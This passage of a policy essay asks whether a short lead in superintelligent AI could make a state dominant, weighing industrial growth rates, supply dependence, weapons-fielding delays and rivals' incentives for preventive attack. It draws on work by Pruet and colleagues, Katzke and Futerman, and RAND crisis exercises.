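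The leader's AI advantage would also have to last long enough for its industry to grow. The United States, with about 17 per cent of world manufacturing, would have to increase its output almost fivefold to match the rest of the world, even if output elsewhere didn't grow. At one doubling a year, this would take about two years and four months. To do it within a six-month AI lead, American industry would have to double its output roughly every 11 weeks from the start. China, with its larger industry, would need about 16 months at one doubling a year.

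People who expect a short lead to compound think superintelligent AI could reach such speeds because it would invent better factories instead of copying existing ones. They also expect it to earn huge sums from software and medicines, and the leader could spend that money on foreign minerals and machines. The leader might then have far more advanced factories before its rival had converted its first car plant to make robots.

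The leader would still depend on other countries for much of what it bought. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the leader demanded too much, ASML could wait six months and deal with the rival instead. Replacing ASML would take the leader many months, even with much better AI. Foreign governments could also tax the new industries on their territory and use the money to buy AI of their own.

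These obstacles matter much less if the leader can stop anyone else from developing equally good AI, for example by sabotage. ASML would then have no other customer to wait for. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the leader would have no equal. If that lasted years, even an ordinary industrial explosion could make the leader dominant, but if it lasted six months, the leader would need growth far faster than in Binder's model.

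### Time to respond

A slow build-up gives rivals a chance to protect themselves. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into an advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, periods of vulnerability can open and close from one year to the next. This can happen even when AI progress is fairly slow, if governments adapt even more slowly.

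The delay in fielding new weapons best protects rivals against those that take longest to build, such as missile defences and ocean sensors, because rivals can see them being built. They may not notice better intelligence software.

The threatened state has fielding delays too, and those can be longer than the attacker's. Columbia-class submarines are an example. In the scenario by Pruet and colleagues, undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, so it would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last submarine's first deployment, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life.

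This scenario is hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues suggest, for example, that superconductors that work at higher temperatures could make it practical to detect the magnetic effect of a submarine's metal hull across large areas, but nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. Even with the science, an attacker would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. It might do that in a few years, which is too little time to replace a submarine fleet. In the meantime, the United States would have to rely on decoys, new tactics or its other nuclear weapons.

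### Time to attack

A visible build-up also gives a rival time and reason to launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop an enemy before it grows stronger. The leader's satellites, factories and launch sites would be vulnerable while they were incomplete, and the rival would know its chances were getting worse.

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI could develop. If its benefits arrive gradually, a state that is behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly and quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than war. They also describe a mixed case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyber operations, and ordinary in others.

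The difference between these cases can be put as a simple calculation. Let V be the loss the rival would suffer if the leader became dominant, p the chance of that if the rival waits, C the cost of attacking, and q the chance that an attack would stop the leader. Waiting costs pV on average. Attacking costs C, plus (1 − q)pV for the chance that it fails. The rival does better by attacking if

C < q × p × V

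Suppose that the rival would lose 100 units if the leader became dominant, and that an attack would lose it 30 units and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing that dominance. The rival does better to wait unless it thinks the leader has more than a 60 per cent chance of becoming dominant. No government could measure these quantities, but the example shows how delay can make an attack either less or more likely. A delay long enough for the rival to build countermeasures lowers the chance of dominance and makes an attack less attractive. The most dangerous case is probably one in which the rival can see the build-up but can't counter it in time, because the chance of dominance stays high and the rival has months or years in which to attack.

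Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive should expect rivals to try to stop it. They suggest that a rival might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons. A leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A close race might therefore provoke less violence at first than a runaway lead, although neither side could count on winning.

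Katzke and Futerman assume that such an attack would have to come before the leader had superintelligence. If a rival could still deter the leader afterwards, they say, the advantage was never decisive. But with a long fielding delay, the advantage could become decisive only later. The rival's missiles would still work when the leader's AI arrived, and might keep working for several years, until the leader had built enough sensors and interceptors to stop them. The rival could wait for clearer evidence, negotiate, and threaten the factories and launch sites later, rather than bomb a data centre on a guess about what the AI inside might become. That makes an early attack less urgent, but makes the last year or two before the new weapons are ready especially tense.

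This extra time calms a rival only if the rival believes it exists. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants advise the US president on a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which participants learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to develop AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

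The participants had to judge both claims without knowing whether either was true. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Participants who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

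Six discussions among advisers are weak evidence of what a president would do, and still weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do. They do suggest that advice in a crisis would depend more on beliefs about the window than on its true length. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. To judge that for weapons, the government would need to know how fast both countries could test and build them, as well as whose AI was better.
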